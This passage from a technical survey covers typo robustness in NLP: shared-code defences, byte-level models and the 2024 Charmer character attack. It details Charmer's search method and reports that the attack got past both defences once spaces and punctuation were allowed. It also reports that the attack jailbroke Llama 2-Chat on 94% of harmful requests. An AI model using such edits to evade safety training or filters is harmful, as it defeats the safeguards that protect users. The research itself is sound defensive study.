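where c(w) is the group that contains w and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists. A word in a group of its own adds nothing to the sum. A group of two words with frequencies a and b contributes −2ab/(a + b), so joining two frequent words costs much more fidelity than joining a frequent word and a rare one.

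### Five words with typos in common

Jones and colleagues use the words "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt" to illustrate the problem. The table shows some typos that could each come from two of these words.

| Typo | Possible sources | Source that sets the code |
|---|---|---|
| aut | at (insertion), aunt (deletion) | at |
| aet | at (insertion), abet (deletion) | at |
| auet | aunt (replacement), abet (replacement) | aunt |
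| abot | abet (replacement), about (deletion) | about |
| aboupt | about (insertion), abrupt (replacement) | about |

Without the rest of the sentence, a reader cannot tell whether "aut" is a typo for "at" or "aunt". Unless the two words share a code, any code given to "aut" will be wrong for at least one of them.

The first of Jones and colleagues' two constructions puts stability above everything else. It draws a graph with a point for each vocabulary word and a line between any two words that share a typo. All the words linked by a chain of lines form a connected component and get the same code, so all the typos of any one vocabulary word map to a single code. The drawback is that chains can also join words that share no typo. "At" and "about", for example, get the same code because each shares a typo with "abet".

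The second construction, agglomerative clustering, looks for the grouping with the highest value of

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C),

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 only stability counts, which gives the connected components, and at 1 every word keeps its own code. The paper's text and pseudocode speak of minimising Φ in places, but Stab and Fid are both higher for better codes, so the method has to maximise it.

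The program begins with each word in its own group. At each step, it makes the merge that raises Φ most, and stops when no merge would raise Φ. For example, suppose "at" makes up 60% of the text, "about" 36%, "aunt" 2%, and "abet" and "abrupt" 1% each. With γ at 0.3, the program first joins "at" and "aunt", then adds "abet" to that group, and then joins "about" and "abrupt".

| Grouping | Stab | Fid | Φ |
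|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate words | −1.06 | 0 | −0.742 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | −1.01 | −0.08 | −0.730 |
| All five together | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.853 |

At this point, only "abet" has typos with two different codes, since "abot" gets the code of "about". Merging the two groups would fix this and raise Φ by 0.007 through stability but lower it by 0.13 through fidelity, because "at" and "about" are both common. The program therefore stops.

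### Accuracy on six tasks

Jones and colleagues trained BERT on coded texts for six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The attacker could make one character edit per word but not change the first or last letter. For agglomerative clustering, they set γ to 0.3 because that value gave the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of SST-2 reviews, and they used the same codes for the other five tasks. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

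| System | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Unknown |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | Unknown |
| BERT with word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | Unknown |
| BERT with connected components | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with agglomerative clustering | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

In the headline comparison, clustered codes had a robust accuracy of 71.3% and the word recogniser scored 35.3%. The recogniser's figure is its accuracy against one limited search, so its robust accuracy may be lower, and the gap in robust accuracy is at least 36 points. Against the same search, clustered codes scored 73.4%, a lead of 38 points.

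The 71.3% may also be very slightly too low. When a text could reach more than 10,000 combinations of codes, Jones and colleagues counted it as an error instead of checking them all. This happened for 0.009% of the test texts.

On SST-2, clustered codes had a robust accuracy of 80.7% with a typo allowed in every word. Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser had reached 75.0% when the attacker could make only one edit in the whole review. Jones and colleagues also compare their result with Huang and colleagues' interval training, whose network classified only 74.2% of reviews correctly even without typos. Part of the lead over interval training must come from BERT, which is much more accurate than the small networks that interval proofs can handle. The attackers also differed, because Huang and colleagues let theirs replace first and last letters and make several replacements in one word, which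 the codes do not cover.

The codes lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average. Based on average accuracy under attack, they give more right answers than plain BERT once about 13% of the texts come from an attacker, and more than the recogniser, which also lowers clean accuracy, once about 5% do.

The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The last column of the next table gives the share of texts whose allowed versions all have the same codes. All figures except BERT's are for agglomerative clustering.

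| Task | BERT, clean | Codes, clean | Codes, robust | Only one coded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review favourable? | 93.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 66% |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 87.7% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 50% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 91.3% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 63% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 84.6% | 69.1% | 62.8% | 35% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 88.6% | 76.6% | 71.9% | 37% |
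| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 71.1% | 59.2% | 49.8% | 25% |

The RTE result is not a real success. The task has two possible answers, so a classifier that ignored the text and always gave the same answer would score about 50%, and no typo could affect it. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, the codes lower clean accuracy by 15.5 points, but the robust accuracy of 62.8% is still well above chance.

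### How many inputs an attacker can reach

Most texts in RTE and SST-2 have fewer than nine coded versions, even though only a quarter of those in RTE have just one. For example, a review with three words that can each have either of two codes has eight versions, so running the classifier eight times is enough to check it.

Tasks with fewer single-version texts also tend to lose more accuracy to typos. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is 2.4 points on SST-2 and 9.4 on RTE. Length probably explains part of this, since each extra word is another chance for a typo to change a word's code.

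Connected components raise the share of texts with only one coded version to 87% on SST-2 and 40% on RTE. The remaining texts must contain words outside the vocabulary, because each word inside it can reach only one code. For example, a rare surname that resembles no vocabulary word becomes the hidden-word symbol, but one edit may bring it close enough to a common word to receive that word's code instead. These cases did little damage on SST-2, where connected components gave 80.6% clean accuracy and 80.1% robust accuracy.

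Jones and colleagues tried different values of γ on SST-2. As γ rose from 0, clean accuracy improved, but the attacker also became more able to change the codes. Robust accuracy therefore rose at first and then fell.

They could also calculate exact robust accuracy for an attacker who may edit only a few words. On every task, an attacker with four edits lowered accuracy as much as one who could edit every word. Since most words can reach only one code, an attacker probably runs out of useful edits quickly.

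### Scrambled inner letters

Codes work even better against an attacker who may rearrange all the inner letters of every word but cannot add, remove or replace any. A word's code then depends only on its first letter, its last letter and its inner letters in any order, which is the same information the semi-character network uses. No rearrangement changes these, even in words outside the vocabulary, so a text and all its rearranged versions get the same codes.

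As a result, clean accuracy and robust accuracy are identical, at 81.4% on average. Undefended BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under a search that tried five random rearrangements of each word. The defence lowers clean accuracy by 4.8 points, about half the drop from the codes for single edits, because relatively few words are rearrangements of each other. On SST-2 the drop is only 0.6 points. The classifier can no longer distinguish between "form" and "from", but "at" and "aunt" keep separate codes.

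### What the codes lose

Nguyen and Chen (2023) show in *FiRo* how clustered codes can change an ordinary sentence. The "host of Jeopardy!" becomes the "heart of jeopardy!", and "a minor heart attack in Los Angeles" becomes "a mother heart attack in less angeles". No single typo could come from both "host" and "heart", but other words, such as "hurt", can link them, because "hort" could be a typo of "host" or "hurt", and "hert" of "hurt" or "heart". Agglomerative clustering forms fewer such chains than connected components do, but does not eliminate them.

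The coded sentence looks worse to a human reader than it is for the classifier. Jia (2020) points out in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* that the codes ignore context, but the classifier that receives them can use it heavily. A classifier trained on coded text can learn that "heart" next to the name of a television programme probably means a host. But it cannot recover a distinction the codes have removed completely. If "minor" and "mother" share a code, "The minor was arrested" and "The mother was arrested" become the same input.

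This probably explains why tasks that depend on exact meaning lost the most accuracy on clean text. The losses were smallest on the two tasks of judging whether sentences mean the same thing, at 3.9 points on MRPC and 6.3 on QQP. A word that occurs in both sentences gets the same code in both, so the classifier can still measure how much the sentences overlap. Overlap is less useful for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

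The codes are also unsuitable when people need to read the result. Keller and colleagues note that the codes, unlike a spelling corrector, do not restore the original sentence.

Giving several words the same code loses less information when the words have similar meanings. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had already used shared codes to defend against word substitutions. It gave each cluster of synonyms one code and trained the classifier on the encoded text. "Film" and "movie" can share a code with little loss in most tasks, but words that share a typo usually have unrelated meanings.

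A less strict approach gives related spellings similar representations instead of identical ones. Sperduti and Moreo describe a method by Doval and colleagues (2019) that uses "bridge words", strings made by deleting one letter. Both "friend" and "freind" can become "frind", and training on such strings in the same contexts brings the representations of the two spellings closer together. Some bridge words are real words, such as "fiend", which can introduce errors. Another method, by Sankar and colleagues (2021), computes a short binary code from a word's letter sequences and other features, so a misspelling tends to get a code similar to the original's. These methods preserve more differences between words, but they leave the attacker many distinct inputs to try, so exact checking is still not easy.

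### Adding context

A reader who sees "We arrived aut noon" can tell from context that "aut" means "at". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect spelling corrector would have higher fidelity than their codes and be just as stable. But real correctors make mistakes, and each mistake can give the classifier another input. If a word's code depends on its neighbours, a typo in one word can also change the code of the next. A program then can't list each word's possible codes separately, and calculating robust accuracy may again require an impossibly long search. Jones and colleagues left stable codes that use context to future work.

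Nguyen and Chen's system, FiRo, limits both the context and the choice of words. For each word in the text, it lists the vocabulary words within one edit, always fewer than 100 out of 100,000. It then picks the most probable one, using the word's own letters and its two immediate neighbours. If h_i is the numerical representation of word i, the system uses

α h_i + ½(1 − α)(h_{i−1} + h_{i+1}),

where α is now a weight that it learns in training. With α at 0.8, for example, the word itself would count for 80% and each neighbour for 10%. A typo can therefore affect the choice for the words next to it but not for words further away. When Nguyen and Chen replaced this average with self-attention of the kind BERT uses, the system became less robust.

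They compared FiRo with clustered codes on texts with up to ten random typos. FiRo's output matched 91.0% of the original words, compared with 67.8% for the codes. This measure disadvantages the codes, because it counts "heart" for "host" as an error every time, even though a classifier can learn what the code means. FiRo also worked well with a BERT trained only on ordinary text, whereas the codes require retraining.

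FiRo gave higher accuracy than the codes when the attacker had to plan the typos on a separate copy of BERT. When the attacker could test typos on the complete defended system, the result depended on BERT's training text and the number of edited words. With BERT trained on each method's output, FiRo did better for up to three edited words, and the codes did better beyond that. With BERT trained on ordinary text, FiRo did better for up to five edited words.

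Keller and colleagues' system uses much more context, since BERT predicts each word from the whole sentence. Removing BERT made the restored sentences considerably worse, but removing the Levenshtein distance made them worse still. An attack that alters many words often leaves too little intact context to identify the altered ones.

Neither system comes with a guarantee. Nguyen and Chen report only accuracy under attack, so a better search could reduce FiRo's scores. The 71.3% for clustered codes is a minimum against any attack that follows the rules, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues later defeated the codes by lifting the restrictions on letters.

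## Models that read characters or bytes, 2019 to 2026

Word recognisers and shared codes replace words before the classifier receives them, and a wrong replacement can remove information useful for classification. Another approach leaves the text unchanged and alters how the model represents it, so that a misspelled word has a representation close to that of the intended word. Sperduti and Moreo connect this idea with the rise of deep learning, since a network that can learn its own representation of the input may not need a separate correction step.

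### One swap, two tokens

*TokSuite* gives an example of the problem these models try to avoid. In mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, "doctor" is a single token, but swapping its last two letters splits it into "doc" and "##tro". mBERT learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in training. When it reads "doctro", it starts from the vectors for "doc", which is also short for "document", and "##tro", which means nothing by itself, instead of the vector for "doctor". The later layers of large models can often still recover the word.

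Tao and colleagues measured this effect in five families of tokenizers. When they replaced 10% of the characters at random, each replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, whereas deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. For the same number of changed tokens, altering words shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as altering characters, so the token count does not fully determine the damage.

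### Moving a typo's vector towards the right word

*Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) builds on FastText, which computes a word's vector by adding up the vectors of all the sequences of three to six letters in the word, plus a vector for the word itself if it is in the vocabulary. A misspelling therefore gets a vector even if it never occurred in training. But "doctro" shares only the sequences "doc", "oct" and "doct" with "doctor", so the two vectors may be far apart.

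FastText learns by predicting which words occur near each other. Edizel and colleagues added a second goal, which is to give each misspelling a vector close to that of its source word. Their combined loss is

L = (1 − α) L_FT + α (|T| / |M|) L_SC,

where L_FT is FastText's usual loss and L_SC is the loss for misspellings. L_SC falls when a misspelling's vector becomes more similar to the correct word's and less similar to those of random words. The weight α sets the balance between the two goals. |T| is the number of words in the training text, 4.3 billion, and |M| is the number of misspellings, 20 million. Their ratio, about 216, stops the larger dataset from dominating. A program generated the misspellings by imitating errors that people had made and then corrected in Facebook searches.

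Edizel and colleagues tested the vectors in a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table gives the program's scores, out of 100, on text in which every word is misspelled.

| Text used to train the labelling program | FastText | With misspelling loss (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelled | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% of words misspelled | 65.7 | 68.9 |
| All words misspelled | 79.7 | 81.2 |

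The new vectors raised scores by up to 3.2 points, but misspelling a tenth of the training text raised them by 35. On correctly spelled text, both kinds of vector scored about 94.3. Increasing α to 0.99 improved the first-row score to 32.6 but lowered the score on correctly spelled text to 90.9.

These vectors also ignore context. "Aut" has the same vector whether the writer meant "at" or "aunt", so a later part of the system has to identify the intended word.

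### Building a word from its letters

*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) keeps BERT's main network, which uses context, but replaces its word-pieces with whole-word vectors built from letters. Each letter becomes a list of 16 numbers. Filters for patterns of one to seven letters slide along the word, and the model keeps each filter's strongest response. Further layers turn these responses into a single vector for the word.

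"Doctro" therefore remains one input, just like "doctor". Filters that respond to "doc" or "oct" give the same response to both spellings, but filters that respond to "tor" do not. Training determines how close the vectors for the two spellings are.

The noise test used pairs of sentences from a medical dataset, and the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. El Boukkouri and colleagues gave each word in the test text a 40% chance of one random character edit of any of the four kinds. CharacterBERT's lead over a BERT they had trained in the same way was then about 5 points, up from less than 1 point on unaltered text. When they also misspelled the training text, both models became more robust and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

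### Characters and bytes without words

CharacterBERT still requires text to be split into words. *CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) removed this step. Its model applies eight functions to each character's Unicode number to look up eight short vectors, which it joins into one. It then combines information from nearby characters before condensing every four positions into one, so that 2,048 characters become 512 inputs to the main network.

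Replacing a letter in "doctor" changes one of its six initial vectors. Inserting a letter has a larger effect because it shifts every later character by one place, which changes which characters fall into each group of four. The model mixes nearby characters before grouping them, which probably reduces the effect.

Tao and colleagues later compared CANINE with three subword models, including BERT, after training all four identically to judge sentence similarity. When 10% of the characters were replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of the score it had on unaltered text, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when 10% of the words were missing, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character noise. In a separate experiment, training BERT on noisy text raised the share it kept from 52% to only 59%.

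*ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) made the simplest change. The model reads the individual bytes in which computers store text, without grouping them, and has a vector for each of the 256 possible byte values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so "doctor" and "doctro" each become six vectors, of which the first four are identical. The network has to learn how these vectors combine into words.

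Xue and colleagues compared ByT5 with mT5, a subword model with the same number of parameters, on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. On unaltered text, mT5 scored 81.1% and ByT5 scored 79.7%. The table shows how many points each model lost with each of five kinds of noise. The last two columns give the losses when the training text contained the same noise.

| Noise | mT5 | ByT5 | mT5, noise in training | ByT5, noise in training |
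|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of characters repeated one to three times | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Capitals with spaces ("A N O W L") | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less every time, but its largest advantages were on unusual capitals and spacing. Deletions are closer to ordinary typos, although deleting 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, far more than most typists misspell. With deletions in the training text, mT5 scored 70.9% and ByT5 71.5%. The difference was larger on a question-answering task, where mT5 scored 61.3 and ByT5 68.2.

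### Grouping bytes by how predictable they are

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, grouped bytes to save computation but avoided groups of a fixed size, which can divide the same word differently in different places. Their model, BLT, forms groups called patches. A small language model reads the text and estimates the probability p(v) of each possible next byte v. Its uncertainty is the entropy

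H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

which is low when one byte is very likely and high when many are plausible. A new patch begins where H passes a threshold or, in another version, rises sharply. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and so is the "e" after it, but the rest of the name is easy and forms one long patch.

For each byte, BLT also looks up vectors for the sequences of three to eight bytes that end there, and adds them to the byte's own vector. A small network then combines the bytes of each patch into one vector for the main network. In "doctro", the unexpected "r" probably makes the next letter harder to predict, so a new patch may begin at the "o". A typo can therefore split a word in BLT too, but BLT builds the vectors of the new patches from their letters instead of taking them from a fixed list of tokens. The typo still affects more than its own byte, because a replaced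 letter in the middle of a text belongs to 33 of the sequences of three to eight bytes.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a subword model with Llama 3's tokenizer on the same data, each with 8 billion parameters. They tested both on HellaSwag, along with Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 16 times as much data. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best of four endings for a passage, so guessing scores 25%.

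| Noise | Subword, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Capitals with spaces | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

BLT averages 65.1% over the five kinds of noise, although the paper prints 64.3%. The subword model averages 56.9% and Llama 3.1 64.3%. Reading bytes therefore gave about as much robustness as training on 16 times the data. Deletions still hurt both BLT and Llama 3.1, and BLT lost 22 points to them.

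### Converted models in 2026

Training a byte-level model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted existing subword models. They kept the main network of Llama 3.2 or Qwen 3, added layers that group bytes, and trained the result to imitate the original model.

The converted models were no more robust than the originals. Bao and colleagues measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing on HellaSwag remained under the same five kinds of noise. The original Qwen model kept 68.3%. A version that read bytes but still wrote tokens kept 65.8%, and one that both read and wrote bytes kept 53.4%. For Llama, the figures were 59.7%, 59.1% and 55.4%. By the same formula, BLT kept 72% and the subword model trained on the same data kept 59%.

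Bao and colleagues traced part of the weakness to the grouping. Their models had learned to end a group just before each space, so extra or missing spaces produced bad groups. Penalising this behaviour made accuracy fall less under noise, but lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 72.9% to 58.5%. The converted models had learned to copy a subword tokenizer's boundaries, so their results are weak evidence about byte-level models trained from scratch.

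After training on noisy HellaSwag questions, the converted Llama that wrote tokens kept 69.9% of its advantage over guessing, and the original kept 68.7%. This small lead came mostly from capitals with spaces. On deleted characters, the original subword model was 59.3% accurate and the converted model 58.3%.

### Random noise and chosen edits

In Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the character-level classifier lost a larger share of its correct answers than the word-level and subword ones. That experiment measured accuracy under the most harmful edit an attacker could find, whereas the noise tests above measure average accuracy under random edits, so its result does not necessarily contradict these models' robustness.

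A model can handle random typos well and still often fail against an attacker who picks the worst one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a review has 1,500 possible single edits, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of making a character-level model wrong. The model is right after 99.9% of random typos, but the chance that all 1,500 edits are harmless is only 0.999^1500, or 22%. Now suppose a word-level model turns every typo into UNK, so the attacker can only choose which of 12 words to erase, and each erasure has an independent 3% chance of causing an error. This model is right after only 97% of random typos, but it has a 0.97^12, or 69%, chance of being right after the worst one.

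ByT5 and BLT also receive each misspelling as a different input, so their design doesn't reduce the number of options an attacker can try. CharacterBERT builds its word vectors much like the network that HotFlip attacked successfully. Still, the earlier results don't transfer directly. Pruthi and colleagues' character-level classifier was a small network that made many errors even on unaltered reviews, and an attacker might find fewer harmful edits against a large pre-trained model.

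Xue and colleagues describe their test with unfamiliar noise as relevant to both adversarial and accidental misspellings, but random noise cannot establish robustness to adversarial ones. Tao and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two and test only random noise. The tests of CharacterBERT, BLT and the converted models also used random noise, so none of these experiments measures both average and worst-case accuracy for the same byte-level model.

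### Longer inputs and limited use

Subword tokens average about four characters, so a model that reads single characters has about four times as many positions to process. Clark and colleagues point out that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, which makes it about 16 times as large. CANINE avoids most of this increase by grouping characters, and its speed stays close to BERT's.

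ByT5 has no such grouping. Its pre-training took about 33% longer than mT5's, on only a quarter as much text. In use, it was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 on XNLI and 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents, but about as fast at converting single words into their pronunciation. CharacterBERT, which has one input per word, was on average slightly faster in use than BERT. Its pre-training took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT, mainly because it could not use a shortcut that depends on BERT's word-piece vocabulary.

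BLT largely removes the extra computation needed to process long byte sequences. With patches of about 4.5 bytes, it matched or slightly beat the subword model for the same training computation. With patches of 8 bytes, it would need nearly 50% less computation at inference than a model using Llama 3's tokens.

Other byte-level designs have not done as well. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) still describes byte-level models as consistently behind subword ones in training efficiency and performance. Bao and colleagues compared models of about a billion parameters on seven tasks, using mostly published scores. BLT averaged 62.8%, the subword model OLMo 2 61.9%, and three other byte-level models between 57.6% and 60.4%.

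A developer who already has a good subword model can switch to bytes either by training a new model on trillions of bytes or by converting the existing one. Bao and colleagues' conversion needed only 125 billion bytes, but the versions that both read and wrote bytes lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy on average. Sperduti and Moreo found that few new methods for handling misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived, and suggest that the cost of experimenting with such models is a likely reason.

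## An attack that dropped the defences' assumptions, 2024

Researchers tested byte-level models mostly on random noise. In 2024, the best-known defences against deliberate typos were still Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and Jones and colleagues' shared codes. The recogniser had restored much of BERT's accuracy under attack, and the codes had a robustness guarantee.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues wrote that character attacks had "lost relevance" because of these results. Researchers had also turned from typos to word substitution because it suits attacks that use a model's gradients. Those attacks choose among whole tokens, but a single wrong letter can change how a word splits into tokens. To test whether the defences were as strong as they seemed, Abad Rocamora and colleagues built a new character attack, Charmer, and ran it with and without the limits that earlier tests had placed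 on the attacker.

### The five rules

They summarised those limits in five rules, counting anything between two spaces as a word:

- The attacker may not edit the same word twice.
- The first character of a word must stay the same.
- The last character of a word must stay the same.
- Words of fewer than four characters are off limits.
- Edits may use only lowercase English letters, so the attacker cannot add a space, a digit, a capital or a punctuation mark.

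"Chrming" for "charming" obeys all five. "Ch rming" breaks only the lowercase rule, and "%harming" breaks that rule and the one about first characters.

The list does not match either defence exactly. Pruthi and colleagues restricted the attacker further, while Jones and colleagues allowed edits to short words.

Research on reading gives some support to the rules about first and last letters, but no reason to exclude spaces and punctuation. Spammers use both, as in Lee and Ng's examples "v1@gra" and "mort gage".

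### How Charmer searches

Charmer divides a text into full and empty slots, as in the earlier count of single edits, and repeats four steps:

1. Put a space in each slot in turn, or empty the slot if it already holds a space, and measure the classifier's loss each time.
2. Keep the 20 slots where this raised the loss most.
3. Try every character of the alphabet in each of those slots, and also try leaving the slot empty.
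4. Keep the single edit that gives the highest loss. Stop if the classifier is now wrong, and otherwise start again from the edited text.

The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one:

loss = max f(x′)_k − f(x′)_y, where the maximum runs over all labels k other than y.

Suppose a classifier gives a favourable review a score of 3.1 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". The loss is 0.4 − 3.1 = −2.7. If an edit changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.9, the loss rises to 0.7. A loss above zero means the attack has succeeded.

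For an average SST-2 review, ranking the slots takes about 214 tests and trying each of 55 characters, or none, in the best 20 takes another 20 × 56 = 1,120, so one round takes about 1,330. Ten rounds, the limit for most of the experiments, take about 13,000 tests, although the upper bound on the number of ten-edit versions is around 10^41. Charmer needs far fewer tests because it makes one edit before searching for the next, so each extra edit adds a round of tests instead of multiplying the total.

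The search is greedy, so it can miss harmful combinations. The ranking is also approximate, since a slot where a space does little damage might still be a good place for another character. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that testing more than 20 slots raised the success rate only slightly, and that picking 20 slots at random did much worse.

Several earlier attacks had also ranked parts of the text before editing them. DeepWordBug ranks words once and makes random typos in them, while Charmer ranks single character positions and ranks them again after every edit. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues skips the ranking and tries every edit, which is slow on long texts. On AG's News, it took an average of 49 seconds per story, compared with 9 for Charmer.

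Charmer needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a version that uses gradients to choose among the candidate texts. It was somewhat faster but fooled BERT on only 86.9% of the news stories, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary version.

### Results without a defence

The table compares Charmer run with no rules to TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces important words with similar ones. Both attacks target BERT without any defence, and the distance is the average Levenshtein distance from the original text.

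| Task | Charmer: success | Distance | TextFooler: success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 1.47 | 95.16% | 17.17 |
| MNLI | 100% | 1.14 | 92.26% | 9.83 |
| AG's News | 98.51% | 3.68 | 78.98% | 53.18 |
| QNLI | 97.68% | 1.94 | 80.64% | 23.42 |
| RTE | 97.01% | 1.55 | 79.60% | 7.42 |

Charmer fooled BERT on every SST-2 review that BERT had classified correctly, usually with one or two edits. Edit distances make word substitution look worse than it is, because replacing a single word can change ten letters. A fairer measure may be the similarity between the original and altered texts, as measured by a neural network for comparing sentences. On SST-2, this averaged 0.90 for Charmer and 0.82 for TextFooler. Charmer also scored higher on the other tasks except RTE, where TextFooler scored slightly higher.

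Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, can favour word substitutions over typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show why it is a poor test of whether meaning survives. The language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, even though the typo keeps the meaning and "bad" reverses it. A defender might use a filter to flag texts with unusually high perplexity, but it would also flag ordinary typing errors.

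They also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model that Meta had released in 2023. They asked it whether each review was positive or negative and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A faster version of Charmer, which tries characters in only one slot per round, succeeded on 95.47% of SST-2 reviews at an average distance of 2.55, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.79% at a distance of 20.91. Llama 2 is several generations old, so these figures mainly show that the weakness was not limited to BERT.

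The same method made Llama 2 comply with 94% of 50 harmful requests that its safety training should have made it refuse. It needed an average of 28 edits per request, far more than a reader would accept as typos.

Charmer's edits usually work only on the model it attacked. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried the edited texts on other models, the highest success rate was 55.48%, and on AG's News it never exceeded 9.77%. An attacker therefore needs to submit hundreds or thousands of versions of a text to the target system and see its scores. A service that limits queries or returns only labels would be harder to attack this way.

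### Lifting the rules one at a time

In the main experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each defence in front of BERT and attacked the defended model on SST-2. The recogniser used the neutral word as its fallback, and the codes came from agglomerative clustering. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.53% with the recogniser and 83.94% with the codes. The table shows Charmer's success rates.

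| Rules for the attacker | Word recogniser | Shared codes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except the ban on editing a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All except the short-word rule | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except the last-character rule | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except the first-character rule | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except the lowercase rule | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

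When all the rules applied, the codes failed on only 7 of the 732 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. They failed on 718 once the attacker could use spaces, punctuation and other characters.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe both defences as effective under the rules, but this overstates how well the recogniser worked. The attack's success rate was still 70.34%, which cuts accuracy with the recogniser in place from 88.5% to about 26%. Pruthi and colleagues had measured 68.0% accuracy under attack, but their attacker made at most two edits and had fewer options for each. Without the rules, the recogniser made the attack slightly easier, reducing the average number of edits Charmer needed from 1.47 to 1.28.

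Spaces do so much damage because both defences process text one word at a time. A space inside a word splits it into two strings, and the defence finds a replacement for each.

| Original word | Altered version | Defence | What BERT receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | ch rming | Recogniser | cold running |
| desperate | des perate | Recogniser | does pleasure |
| desperate | desp rate | Codes | deep role |
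| astounding | asto nding | Codes | also nothing |

The replacement can do more harm than the typo. "Ch rming" still contains most of "charming", but "cold running" is unrelated to it. An unusual character can also erase a word completely, as when the codes turned "æharming" into [MASK], the symbol that BERT uses for a hidden word.

Against both defences, changing the first character helped the attacker more than changing the last. This fits earlier findings that first letters matter more, both for human readers and for the semi-character network inside the recogniser.

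The 5.46% figure for editing a word twice may be too low. Most single edits leave a word's code unchanged, so the classifier's loss stays the same and Charmer can't use it to choose which word to edit again. A search that tried pairs of edits in the same word might find many more failures.

Results on three other tasks were similar. Lifting the lowercase rule raised the attack's success rate against the codes from 2.93% to 96.63% on MNLI and from 1.05% to 94.62% on QNLI. On RTE it rose from 2.96% to only 57.04%, but this classifier was just 48.74% accurate without any typos, so the lower success rate is little evidence of robustness.

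Small differences between these rates are unreliable. On QNLI, allowing edits to short words lowered the attack's success rate against the codes from 1.05% to 0.79%. Allowing more edits cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the drop must come from the search taking a different path.

### A true guarantee for a limited set of edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences create a false sense of robustness. Their criticism of the codes applies to how people interpreted the guarantee, not to the guarantee itself. Jones and colleagues had stated that it covered one edit per word, using letters, with the first and last characters unchanged. The 0.96% agrees with their calculations, and the short-word rule made no difference because they had always allowed edits to short words.

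Extending the codes to more edits would probably lower accuracy on unaltered text further. With first letters fixed, "bat", "cat" and "hat" have no typos in common. If an attacker may delete the first letter, all three can become "at", so they must either be grouped under one code or have codes that the attacker can change. Edits to spaces are harder still to cover, because the guarantee depends on listing each word's possible codes separately.

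### Does the altered text keep its meaning?

One objection to the attack is that editing an outer letter can destroy a word, as happened in some of Charmer's own output. In an MNLI sentence about some articles that "are not able to be searched", Charmer changed "not" to "Got". The correct label depends on the original word, which a reader of the altered sentence can only guess. In a film review, Charmer changed "charming" to "%harming", which contains a word with nearly the opposite meaning.

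Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that the rules protect every individual word, while a classifier has to judge the whole sentence. For example, a review that calls a film "a %harming and often affecting journey" is still favourable. This argument works well when a text gives several clues to its label, but poorly when the label depends on a single word such as "not".

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report only automatic similarity scores for Charmer, so the share of its unrestricted attacks that preserve meaning is unknown. People could settle this by labelling the altered texts, as they did for the attack by Pruthi and colleagues.

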